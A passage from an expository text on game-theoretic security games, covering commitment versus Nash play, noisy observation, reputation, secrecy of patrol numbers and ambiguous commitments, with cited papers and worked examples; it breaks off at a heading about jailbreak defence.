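The game in the bottom row also requires a stronger commitment, because the attacker has to believe that she will run checks she would always rather skip, even if she knew that they would catch somebody. In the original inspection game, she would want to inspect if she knew that a violation was coming.

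### Several types of attacker

A defender may not know whether the next attacker will be a thief or a saboteur. Game theorists model this by giving the attacker several possible *types*, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. The original work on the Los Angeles checkpoints used such a model, but much of the later research on security games dropped it. Li and colleagues note that Stackelberg and Nash strategies generally differ when there are several types.

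The second of the two-attack games above becomes an example if there is only one attack, which comes from one of two equally likely types of attacker. The first type has the attacker payoffs in that table, so he always hits target 1. The second has the same payoffs at targets 2 and 3 but no interest in target 1. A patrol saves the defender 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average at target 1 and at most 1/2 elsewhere, so without commitment she always guards target 1. The second type then hits target 2, and the defender's expected payoff is −5. If she commits to splitting the patrol evenly between targets 1 and 2, the second type can be steered to target 3 and she gets −1. Each patrol covers a single target, so schedules don't cause the difference.

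Li and colleagues proved that Nash equilibria are still interchangeable. They also give an algorithm that finds an equilibrium by starting with no patrols and gradually adding them, while adjusting the attackers' strategies to maintain the equilibrium. The algorithm needed few steps in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always would.

Finding the best commitment is strongly NP-hard, even if each attacker type attacks only one target. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each variable has one target for itself and one for its negation, and fully covering a target means that the variable or negation it represents is false. The attacker types are chosen so that the defender can reach a certain payoff only if her coverage describes an assignment that satisfies every clause.

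With only a few attacker types, the defender can still solve a linear program for every combination of their replies. Three types and 100 targets require a million programs. Ten types would require 10^20, which is too many to solve.

### Several defenders

When different owners protect different targets, each can commit to a level of protection before the attacker moves, but must also respond to the other owners. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) shows that the defenders may have no equilibrium among themselves, even if they can randomize.

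In the simplest version, *n* defenders each own one identical target. A defender loses *v* if their target is successfully attacked. Full protection costs *c*, and partial protection costs proportionally less. The attacker picks the least protected target and chooses at random if several are tied. If all the targets have the same partial protection, any defender can add a little more and send the attacker to another target, so protection keeps rising. Once every target is fully protected, each defender pays *c*, and one who drops all protection loses *v* instead. An equilibrium therefore exists only if *v* is at least *c*, and every target is fully protected in that equilibrium.

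If *v* is less than *c*, the owners come closest to an equilibrium when each protects their target with probability *v*/*c*. No owner can then gain more than *v*(*c* − *v*)/(*cn*) by changing strategy. With ten owners, *v* = 1 and *c* = 2, each owner protects half the time, at an average cost of 1, and the attacker still succeeds half the time. The owners lose 10.5 in total on average, whereas a single owner of all ten targets would leave them unprotected and lose 1.

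Owners with a fixed number of guards are in a better position, because they cannot overspend. In *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) proved that games with several defenders always have an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy. The defenders may still waste some of their guards' time. If two defenders each toss a coin to decide which of two doors their one guard will cover, each door is covered only three quarters of the time, although coordinated guards could cover both all the time. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) notes that, for this kind of reason, uncoordinated defenders may be unable to limit the attacker as tightly as the same guards could under one command.

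### Three players and choices of effort

With three or more players, it is not obvious what commitment should mean. Korzhyk considers having one player commit while the others play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, but they might have several equilibria to choose from. He also considers having the players commit one after another, but then somebody has to decide the order. He proposes instead that the leader commit to a *correlated strategy*, in which she acts as the mediator of a correlated equilibrium and is bound to play her own part. This agrees with the usual Stackelberg model when there are two players, and a computer can find the best such strategy in polynomial time.

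*Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which the players move in sequence. Each player chooses a single number, such as a level of effort, without randomizing. In one example, a defender faces an attacker trying to take over a computer system and an insider who sells the attacker information. The defender chooses a defence rate *x*, the insider sells an amount of information *y*, and the attacker chooses an attack rate *z*. The defender's payoff is *x*/(2*z*) − *C*_D · *x*, where *C*_D is the cost of each defensive action. The attacker's cost per unit of *z* is *C*_A(1 − *y*)², which falls as the insider sells more information.

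Suppose that *C*_A is 1, *C*_D is 0.5, and the insider sells as much as he can, which is *y* = 0.5. The outcomes are then:

| | Defence rate | Attack rate | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| With commitment | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

When the defender commits, she defends at a quarter of her Nash equilibrium rate. The attacker's best response to a higher defence rate is to attack more often, so the defender gains by committing to a lower rate. But once the attacker has settled on the lower attack rate, she would like to raise her defence rate again.

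The two solutions coincide if a limit on the defender's effort binds both with and without commitment. For example, if she can defend at a rate of at most 0.1, she defends at 0.1 either way. Xu and colleagues show that this happens when the attack cost is high enough relative to the square of the defence cost. The solutions can also coincide at the lowest permitted defence rate.

The general test compares how the leader's payoff changes with her effort, at her committed choice, when the other players react and when they don't. If her effort is at a limit and both slopes favour going past it, she has no reason to change it in either setting. The paper also bounds the distance between the two solutions for games that fail the test. It counts the solutions as coinciding only if all three players' choices match, which is stricter than the two-player theorem, where only the defender's choice has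 to match.

In other games of effort, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide only by chance. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* shows that if neither player randomizes, the two are the same only when the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's equals one particular value, which depends on how much each player values the battlefields.

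## What the attacker must observe and believe

Commitment raises the defender's payoff only by changing what the attacker does, so it is useless against an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage.

### A slightly unreliable signal

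Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. Each player chooses S or C. The leader picks the row and her payoff comes first:

| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment both play C and she gets 4. If she commits to S and the follower sees the commitment, he replies with S and she gets 5.

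Now suppose he sees only a signal of her choice, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If he is sure she plays S, he will treat a signal of C as an error and reply with S anyway. But then she can get 6 by switching to C, because his reply won't change. So she cannot play S for certain in equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both play C and he ignores the signal. The same argument works for any error rate above zero.

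Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With a 1% error rate, the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be correct or an error, so the follower is willing to respond to it. He plays C about half the time after that signal, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. Her expected payoff is about 4.99.

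With an error rate of ε, she plays S with probability 1 − ε and gets 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε). Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, she plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that small noise also preserves at least one of the noise-free outcomes in generic games with more players.

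The theory therefore allows commitment to survive noise but does not guarantee it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on 120 economics students, who played five rounds against changing opponents. Each error rate had 20 leaders:

| Error rate | Leaders who chose S in round 1 | Leaders who chose S in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
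| 10% | 7 | 14 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, leaders give up on S when there is noise, but the leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment chose it more often as they gained experience. Huck and Müller suspect that the students who played without noise got bored because the game was so simple. By contrast, Schlag (2001) analysed many models of learning and evolution and found that in almost all of them, play can settle on the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage.

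Bagwell's argument also requires the follower to have a single best reply to each of the leader's actions. He doesn't in the three-target game, because equal coverage leaves the attacker indifferent. Suppose a spy tells the attacker whether coverage is equal and is wrong with probability ε. The attacker could attack target 3 if the spy reports equal coverage and target 1 otherwise. The defender then gets 1 − 2ε/3 from equal coverage, and no other odds are better for her if ε is below 1/4. Noise therefore need not destroy her gain, although the attacker has no positive reason to use the spy's report in this way.

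### When surveillance costs something

An attacker who can observe the defender's strategy perfectly may still have to pay to do so. *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2007) shows that in a class of contests, even a tiny observation cost removes the value of commitment.

In these contests, two players spend effort to win a prize, and the leader chooses her effort first. The follower can pay to see how much she spent. But if he can predict her effort, he has no reason to pay, and if he isn't going to look, she has no reason to choose an effort level meant to influence him. She could make looking worthwhile by randomizing, but she always has a single best effort level, so she would rather choose that. The players therefore spend exactly what they would if they moved at the same time.

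In their 2005 working paper, Morgan and Várdy contrast contests with tournaments, in which the follower can pay to see what the leader's effort achieved. A long jumper, for example, sees how far her rival jumped. The distance depends partly on luck, so she cannot predict it even if she knows how hard the rival tried. Looking is therefore worth a small cost, and the rival, as leader, keeps her full advantage.

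Other changes to the model also restore the advantage. According to the working paper, Várdy had already shown that randomization restores it in games with finitely many actions if the observation cost is low enough. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment when the leader is the favourite. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that small observation costs remove the value of commitment in many standard models of competition between firms, but that this value returns if the players are not fully rational.

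A defender who always uses the same odds has a similar problem. An attacker who can calculate those odds has no reason to spend weeks on surveillance to confirm them. If he never looks in the three-target game, the defender cannot steer him to target 3, and she gets 6/11, as in the Nash equilibrium. Publishing the odds saves him the effort of learning them, but he may still have to spend effort checking that they are true.

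### An attacker who may or may not be watching

Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe her strategy. She first chooses her coverage probabilities. With probability *p*, the attacker sees them before he attacks, and otherwise he sees nothing. He never sees which allocation is drawn from them. The model reduces to the Stackelberg game when *p* is 1 and to the game without commitment when *p* is 0.

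If one of the defender's strategies is both a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium choice for every *p*. It is her best choice against an attacker who sees her odds and also her best response to one who has seen nothing and plays his Nash strategy, so no other strategy can do better on average. In a security game with one attack and the subset property, every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can choose her strategy without estimating *p*.

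Her payoff does depend on *p*. In the three-target game, she gets 1 from an attacker who has seen equal coverage and goes to target 3, and 6/11 from one who has seen nothing and plays his Nash mixture. Her expected payoff is

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 6/11 = 6/11 + 5*p*/11

| Chance that the attacker sees the odds | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
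| 1 | 1 |

A ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that he sees her odds is therefore worth 0.045 per attack to her. The strategy is the same in every row.

When *p* is at least 2/3, the three-target game has another equilibrium, in which the attacker goes to target 3 even if he has seen nothing. If the defender always covered target 3, she would get 3 when he isn't watching and 0 when he is, for an average of 3(1 − *p*), which is at most 1. Covering target 3 only somewhat more often is no better. The risk of being seen therefore keeps her at equal coverage, which gives her 1 whether or not he is watching.

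### Choosing between two sets of odds

When the Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ, the defender may need to know *p*. In the earlier game with one patrol and two pairs of targets, the Stackelberg strategy gives her 9.5 if the attacker sees it and −2.5 at worst if he doesn't, while the Nash strategy gives her −2 in both cases. The Stackelberg strategy is better for her if *p* is above 1/24, or about 4%, so a rough estimate of *p* is enough.

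Other games are less convenient. Korzhyk gives an example, from joint work with Conitzer and Parr, in which no single set of odds is stable. The leader picks the row:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| **Down** | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

The leader does well when the follower picks an outer column and badly when he picks an inner one. The follower picks an outer column only if he is fairly sure of her row. If she plays Up with probability *u*, he gets 10*u* from Far left and 8 + *u* from Left, so he is willing to choose Far left when *u* is at least 8/9. By symmetry, he is willing to choose Far right when *u* is at most 1/9.

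In the only equilibrium without commitment, she plays each row half the time, he splits evenly between Left and Right, and she gets 0.5. If he is certain to see her strategy, she can commit to *u* = 8/9. He then chooses Far left, and she gets 9 × 8/9 + 10 × 1/9, or about 9.11. Committing to *u* = 1/9 is equally good.

Now suppose that he sees her strategy with probability 0.99. She still wants *u* to be 8/9 or 1/9, because anything in between would usually send him to an inner column, and anything more extreme gives up some of the cells that pay 10. But she cannot settle on either of them:

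1. Suppose she always chooses *u* = 8/9. A follower who has seen nothing expects this and plays Far left.
2. If she switches to *u* = 1/9, a follower who sees the change plays Far right, and she gets 9.11 as before.
3. A follower who doesn't see the change still plays Far left, and she gets 9 × 1/9 + 10 × 8/9, or about 9.89.
4. The switch therefore pays, so always choosing *u* = 8/9 is not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out always choosing *u* = 1/9.

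In the only equilibrium, the leader chooses *u* = 8/9 or *u* = 1/9 with equal probability. A follower who sees her choice replies with the matching outer column. A follower who sees nothing thinks both rows are equally likely, so he splits between Left and Right. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × 9.11 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 9.03.

The coin toss differs from playing each row half the time, although both give Up an overall probability of one half. If the leader committed to playing each row half the time, a follower who saw this would choose an inner column, and the leader would get only 0.5. A defender in this position should toss the coin once and then keep the chosen odds long enough for an attacker to learn them.

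The leader has infinitely many possible odds to choose from, so nobody can solve the game by listing them all. Korzhyk's algorithm starts with a few sets of odds and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those. It then looks for odds outside the list that would do better against the follower's strategy, using the same kind of linear programs that find a Stackelberg strategy. If it finds any, it adds them to the list and repeats. It always stops after finitely many rounds, and in tests on random games it added very few sets of odds.

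### The temptation to move the patrol

The analysis so far assumes that an attacker who observes the defender's odds sees the true ones. In practice he sees patrols and announcements, and must decide whether they reflect her real strategy. How much he doubts them depends partly on what she could gain by deceiving him.

Under the theorem, the defender can't gain by switching from her Stackelberg strategy against an attacker who plays his Nash strategy, because hers is a best response to it. In the three-target game, she gets 6/11 against him wherever she sends the patrol.

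However, the defender could raise her payoff from 1 to 3 by steering the attacker to target 3 and secretly keeping the patrol there. The 5/11 she gains from commitment therefore depends on his believing that she won't do this. If he doesn't believe it, he has no reason to prefer target 3, and they are back in the game without commitment.

One night's patrol is consistent with both honesty and cheating, so the attacker has to compare the defender's stated odds with a long record of patrols. Small deviations from those odds take much longer to detect than large ones.

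### Reputation

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the standard argument for why a defender can commit. She acts every day, while the attacker can watch for a long time before he acts once. She can therefore build a reputation for playing a particular mixed strategy, even one that is not a best response to his attack.

A simple calculation shows when such a reputation is worth keeping. Suppose attackers go to target 3 as long as the record looks honest, and play the Nash mixture forever once they detect cheating. Let δ be the weight that the defender puts on tomorrow's payoffs relative to today's. If cheating raises her payoff by *g* per attack and takes *T* nights to detect, she prefers to stay honest when

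*g* · (1 − δᵀ) ≤ (5/11) · δᵀ

The left side is what she gains before detection and the right side is what she loses afterwards. How often attacks occur makes no difference, since it affects both sides equally. The detection times below allow about a 5% chance of error in each direction:

| Actual coverage of target 3 | Defender's payoff before detection | Nights to detect | Lowest δ at which she stays honest |
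|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.934 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | about 90 | 0.993 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | about 560 | 0.998 |

Small deviations gain the defender less, but they are harder to deter because they go undetected for so long. With a δ of 0.998 per night, she values a payoff a year from now at a little under half of the same payoff today. An agency that expects to guard the same airport for decades should be at least that patient, but a commander who will leave in three months may not be.

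The calculation assumes that attackers see every patrol and share what they learn, which makes reputation look more effective than it would be if they saw less. An attacker who watches for only two weeks could notice that a defender always guards target 3, but he would have little chance of noticing that she guards it 40% of the time.

### Actions that look alike from outside

A defender can build a reputation only for what outsiders can see. Conitzer models this by grouping together actions that an observer can't distinguish from one another. If a guard can stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones, attackers can learn how often she staffs the visible post, but not how she divides the remaining time between the hidden posts. Within each group, she will therefore choose whichever action is best for her at the time, and the attacker knows this.

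He illustrates this with a game in which the leader picks the row:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays *a*, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, she plays *a* half the time and *b* half the time, the follower plays A, and she gets 6.5.

Now suppose that observers cannot tell *a* from *b* or *c* from *d*. Nobody will believe that she ever plays *b*, because *a* always gives her a higher payoff and looks the same. Her best remaining option is to play *a* and *d* half the time each, while the follower splits evenly between A and B. She would rather play *a* all the time, but observers would notice that. She has no reason to replace *d* with *c*, since both give her 2.5 on average. Her payoff is 3.5, so partial commitment gets her a third of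 the gain from full commitment.

The same reasoning shows which part of the defence needs to be visible in the three-target game. Suppose attackers can see whether the patrol is at one particular target, but cannot tell the other two apart. In each case the defender's best strategy is still equal coverage, but the attacks it can support are different:

| What attackers can see | Defender's payoff |
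|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 |
| Whether the patrol is at target 1 | 0.80 |
| Whether the patrol is at target 2 | 0.67 |
| Whether the patrol is at target 3 | 1 |

If attackers can observe only target 3, the defender gets the full benefit of commitment. She is tempted only to patrol target 3 too often, which attackers would see, and she has no reason to favour target 1 or target 2 when nobody attacks them. If attackers can observe only target 1, she could secretly move the patrol from target 2 to target 3. That temptation disappears only if the attacker chooses target 2 with probability 0.6 and target 3 with probability 0.4, which lowers the defender's payoff to 0.8. A defender who can make only one target observable should choose the one where she would be most tempted to break her commitment.

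The value of a little more visibility varies enormously between games. Conitzer constructs games in which the leader gets almost 1 if observers can distinguish all her actions and almost 0 if any two look alike. In others, she gets 0 if all her actions look alike and almost 1 as soon as observers can distinguish any two groups. When he generated games at random, with 1,000 for each setting, most of the benefit of commitment came from going from one group to two. (He gave the leader a mediator in these tests, which makes the solution easier to compute.)

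More visibility never hurts the leader in Conitzer's model. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a different kind of partial commitment, in which the leader can restrict herself to certain sets of actions. If those sets are intervals that don't overlap, her payoff lies between what she gets with full commitment and what she gets when both players move at once. With more general sets, she can do worse than in any equilibrium without commitment.

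### Checking that the draw was honest

Instead of asking attackers to trust a long record, the defender can let them check each draw after it no longer matters. Standard cryptographic tools make this possible:

1. She publishes the odds and the rule that turns a random number into a patrol assignment.
2. Before each shift, she picks a long secret number and publishes a *hash* of it, a short code that anyone can compute from the number but from which nobody can feasibly recover it.
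3. A public lottery then produces a second number. She combines it with her secret number to determine the draw.
4. After the shift, she reveals her secret number. Anyone can check it against the hash and repeat the calculation.

Her secret number keeps the draw hidden during the shift. The hash stops her from changing that number later, and the lottery stops her from trying many numbers until she finds one that sends the patrol where she wants it.

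With this procedure, attackers no longer need 560 nights to notice a small bias. Suppose the draw sends the patrol to target 1, but the defender moves it to target 3. If observers know where the patrol really went, they can expose her the next morning. She gains 3 if an attack comes that night, then loses 5/11 on every later attack. If δ is above about 0.87, she loses more than she gains, however rarely she cheats. When observers had only a record of past patrols, δ had to be 0.998 to deter her from the smallest deviation in the table.

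The weak point is the requirement that observers know where the patrol went. The cryptography proves which assignment the procedure produced, but not that the guards followed it. The defender needs an inspector, a camera or some other evidence of this that attackers trust, and it must cover the posts where she would be tempted to cheat.

Conitzer's model similarly includes a trusted mediator, who privately tells each player what to do and announces the leader's instructions after the round. The announcement matters even if observers can already see which group of actions the leader chose from. In one of his games, the leader should choose from one group two thirds of the time and from another one third of the time, which gives her an average payoff of 2. If her instructions stay secret, she can sometimes choose from the first group when told to choose from the second, and vice versa. This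 keeps the visible frequencies the same and raises her average payoff to 2⅓. The follower would anticipate this and stop cooperating, so the leader is better off if the mediator reveals her instructions.

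## Secrecy compared with open commitment

The theorem that commitment never leaves the leader worse off assumes that the follower already knows everything except her strategy. In a security game, that includes how many patrols she has. Real defenders often hide this, for example by putting some officers in plain clothes. A defender who can commit only by revealing how many patrols she has can do worse than if she kept the number secret. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) worked out when this happens.

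### One patrol or two

In one example, a police station protects three districts. Each day it has either one patrol or two, with equal probability. An attacker who finds no patrol gains 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. If he meets a patrol, both sides get zero.

| | Coverage of A, B, C with one patrol | Police payoff | Coverage of A, B, C with two patrols | Police payoff | Average |
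|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number revealed** | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −6 | 7/8, 7/8, 1/4 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| **Number hidden** | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | −6 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −3 |

When the police hide the number of patrols, they show one patrol every day and disguise the second when they have one. The attacker knows they do this but can't tell which days have a second patrol. On average, A and B are each covered three quarters of the time, so an attack on either is worth 3 to him, while an attack on C is worth only 2. He therefore splits his attacks between A and B, and on two-patrol days he always meets a patrol.

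An attacker who knew that two patrols were guarding A and B would go to C and take 2, so if the police reveal both patrols, they have to spend some patrol time at C, which leaves A and B less protected. The advantage of hiding depends on having enough one-patrol days. If the police had two patrols on more than two thirds of days, fully covering A and B on those days would make C the better target, and they would have to guard C again.

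### When revealing both patrols is better

Now suppose that a catch in C is worth 8 to the police, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. If the police hide the second patrol, they still get 0, because the attacker never attacks C. If they reveal it and commit, their best coverage is still 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4. The three districts are then equally attractive to the attacker, and he attacks C if we assume that ties are broken in the police's favour. The police get 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5, which is more than they get by hiding the patrol. Revealing it is better for them whenever a catch in C is worth more than 6.

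If the police revealed the second patrol without the commitment, the attacker would mix over all three districts and the police would average −0.75. Revealing the patrol lowers their average payoff by 0.75, and steering the attacker to C raises it by 1.25.

### Results for other games

In the general model, the defender may hide any of her resources, but she cannot pretend to have more than she does. The attacker sees how many she shows and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Guo and colleagues proved that if the game is zero-sum, the defender does at least as well in every equilibrium of this kind as she would under open commitment, however many resources she has.

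A defender who hides some of her patrols can still use the coverage she would have used openly. In a zero-sum game, that coverage guarantees her the open payoff wherever the attacker strikes. Her equilibrium strategy is a best response to the attacker's, so it gives her at least that payoff.

The opposite holds when the defender's possible strengths are similar. Suppose that in the game without commitment, she would spread her coverage over the same targets however many patrols she had. Then there is an equilibrium with hiding in which she does no better than with open commitment, and often much worse.

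The earlier three-target game shows why. A second patrol raises the defender's coverage of each target from 1/3 to 2/3, but the attacker's equilibrium mixture stays the same, so he would do nothing differently if he knew the number. Hiding it therefore gives her only her Nash payoff:

| | Number hidden, no commitment | Number revealed, with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One patrol | 0.55 | 1 |
| Two patrols | 1.09 | 2 |

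To see which effect is larger in other games, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and between one and eight patrols, averaging over 1,000 games per setting. A number ω set how closely the defender's payoffs mirrored the attacker's, from unrelated at 0 to zero-sum at 1. They tested values from 0.8 to 1. On average, hiding gave the defender a higher payoff than open commitment when ω was above about 0.93, and a lower one below that. Hiding also beat the Nash equilibrium with a known number of patrols at every value tested.

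Secrecy most helped defenders with unusually few or unusually many patrols. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker prepares for a roughly average defender, so a defender who is close to average gains little from the attacker's uncertainty.

They argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, which would help explain why real police forces use both secrecy and commitment. But 0.93 is a high threshold. A defender whose payoffs are nine parts the reverse of the attacker's and one part independent does better on average by committing, and real payoffs could easily differ by that much. However, the figures for open commitment assume that the attacker learns the defender's odds perfectly and breaks ties in the defender's favour, which makes openness look better than it would be in practice.

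### Committing without revealing the number

A defender can also combine secrecy with commitment. Before the police know how many patrols they will have, they could publish that A and B will each be covered with probability 3/4, and keep each day's number secret. In the zero-sum version this gives them −3 on average, the same as hiding the number without committing. If a catch in C is worth 8, they still get −3, but revealing the number and committing gives them −2.75 on average, so in that case they should reveal the number as well.

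More generally, if the defender commits in advance to a complete plan, including what she will show at each level of strength, the theorem applies to the whole plan. With ties broken in her favour, she then does at least as well on average as she would without commitment. Commitment can hurt her only if it forces her to reveal something she would rather hide.

Guo and colleagues object to earlier research on plans of this kind because the attacker could learn such a plan only through unlimited surveillance, which they consider unrealistic. If the police published the plan, the attacker would not need surveillance, but the police would still have to prove that they cover A and B three quarters of the time without showing which days have a second patrol. An inspector whom the attacker trusts could confirm the average without publishing the daily numbers.

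### The draw, the odds and the defender's strength

A defender can therefore keep three different things secret, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

A defender who relies on randomization must always hide the outcome of each draw, because a thief who knows where the patrol is tonight will try another door.

Hiding the odds doesn't help against an attacker who can work out the equilibrium. Guo and colleagues rely on this in their model, where the attacker isn't told how often the police disguise a patrol but can infer it by working out what they would do in equilibrium. Secrecy can help against an attacker who cannot do the calculation, because he may make mistakes. In the three-door game the benefit is small, because the thief's worst mistake is to try door C, where he takes 1 instead of 1.2. In games that are not zero-sum, hiding the odds also prevents the defender from steering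 the attacker's choice.

A defender can benefit from hiding her strength even against an attacker who reasons perfectly, as in the police example. Secrecy helps only if knowing her strength would change what he does, and the benefit has to exceed what she could gain by committing openly.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In cryptography, *Kerckhoffs's principle* holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883 in an article on military ciphers. The usual argument is that a system's design will leak sooner or later because many people know it, and that a design is hard to replace, while a key is easy to change.

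A randomized defence fits Kerckhoffs's principle quite well. The outcome of the draw corresponds to the secret key, while the odds and the procedure for drawing from them correspond to the design. The three-door defence meets the principle because publishing its odds leaves the defender no worse off.

However, an attacker can't realistically guess a modern cryptographic key, whereas a thief who tries door A finds it unguarded 40% of the time, so hiding the draw limits the defender's losses but does not prevent them. She also needs a fresh draw each night, while people can use one key for many messages. Kerckhoffs asked only that the enemy's knowledge do no harm, but in a security game that isn't zero-sum, the attacker's knowledge of the odds can benefit the defender, because it lets her steer or deter him.

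Hiding the number of patrols is like hiding a key if the number changes unpredictably from day to day and few people know it. If the station has had the same two patrols for ten years, the number is more like part of the design, and the police should plan on attackers finding it out.

### Publishing a range of odds

A defender can publish a range of odds, such as "between 20% and 60% of cars", instead of exact odds or none. In *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games*, Collina, Derr and Roth (2024) study a leader who commits to a set of mixed strategies without saying which she will use. They assume followers are *ambiguity-averse*, meaning that each picks the response with the best worst-case payoff over the set. The leader also gets her worst-case payoff, so she cannot gain just by announcing a wide set and then picking her favourite strategy from it.

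Vagueness, meaning commitment to a set of strategies instead of a single one, never helps the leader against a single follower who can randomize. Collina and colleagues prove this with a zero-sum game in which the follower tries to maximize his payoff and an opponent picks from the leader's set to minimize it. In equilibrium, the opponent picks some strategy *d* to which the follower's cautious response is also a best response. The leader could have committed to *d* alone, got the same response, and received at least her worst-case payoff over the whole set. The argument fails if the follower cannot randomize, and earlier work on contracts and sales found that vagueness can then help the leader.

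Vagueness can also help when several followers see the same commitment. The slides for *The Value of Ambiguous Commitment with Multiple Followers* (Derr, Collina and Roth, 2026) illustrate this with two farms and an inspector who can visit only one. Each farm can play safe and gain 1, or take a risk and gain 4 if the inspector visits the other farm but 0 if the inspector visits it. The inspector loses whatever the farms gain.

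A farm that knows the odds plays safe only if the chance of a visit is at least 3/4. The inspector cannot give both farms that chance, so at least one takes the risk. Together the farms get at least 4, whatever odds she publishes. If she says only that she will visit one of the farms, each fears a visit and plays safe, and they get 2 in total. If the risk paid *D* instead of 4, the farms would get at least *D* under any published odds and still only 2 under the vague commitment, so there is no limit to how much vagueness can help.

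In zero-sum games, a vague commitment is never better for the leader than the best separate commitments to each follower, if the leader can make them. In other games, it can be better. Suppose the inspector instead earns 1 for each farm that plays safe without a visit. With separate commitments, she must visit each farm with probability 3/4 to keep it safe, so she earns 1/4 from each, or 1/2 in total. With one vague commitment covering both farms, she visits one and earns 1 from the other.

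All of this depends on each farm acting as if the inspector were certain to visit it, although she can visit only one. Farms that worked out the equilibrium would expect a visit half the time, take the risk, and get 4 in total. They would do the same if they recorded past visits and found that she went to each farm equally often. Collina and colleagues cite experiments in which people facing unknown odds guarded against the worst outcome, but a patient attacker can estimate the odds.

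Someone must also choose from the published set. One proposal is to give this choice to a trusted third party, who stays within the set but chooses unpredictably. Delegating the choice matters because, in the model by Bizzotto and colleagues, a leader who keeps it for herself can do worse than with no commitment.

### Announcing where the forces are

A defender who has more than enough resources for one target might also consider announcing that she has guarded it. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies such announcements in a contest where two players divide their budgets among battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Before the contest, one player may publicly place a force on a battlefield and cannot take it back. The opponent either matches that force and wins the battlefield or gives the battlefield up, and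 the two then compete for the rest.

When the two players agree on what each battlefield is worth, the weaker player never gains from such an announcement. The stronger player can gain, but only by placing more than the opponent's entire budget on a sufficiently valuable battlefield. With three times the opponent's budget, she can expect 83% of the total value without an announcement. If one battlefield holds half of the value, she can announce that she is putting slightly more than a third of her budget there, which forces him to withdraw from it. She wins that half and can expect three quarters of the rest, for a total of about 87.5%. The announcement helps her only if the battlefield holds more than a third of the total value, or more than 5/9 if her budget is one and a half times his.

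This is consistent with the result that commitment gains nothing in zero-sum games, because the announcement also limits the opponent's options, as the earlier paper *When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) explains. In the ordinary contest, he only has to keep within his budget on average, so he could sometimes send a larger force to that battlefield. After the announcement, he can only match or withdraw. The stronger player's gain therefore depends on this rule as well as on what she reveals.

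The weaker player can gain from an announcement if the two players value the battlefields differently. Paarporn and colleagues study a case with two battlefields, where each player prefers a different one. Announcing a force on the battlefield that the opponent values less may persuade him to leave it. The announcement is mainly useful for avoiding a bad equilibrium. It usually improves on the player's best equilibrium without an announcement by at most about 1%, but some of these games have three equilibria, and in one example the announcement gave the player up to 20% more than the second-best of them.

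Chandan and colleagues also found that a weaker player can gain when its opponent is also fighting a third player. In their example, two companies defend their data against the same hacker, and one that announces strong protection for some of its servers may gain because the hacker has another company to attack.

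## How far jailbreak defence fits the model

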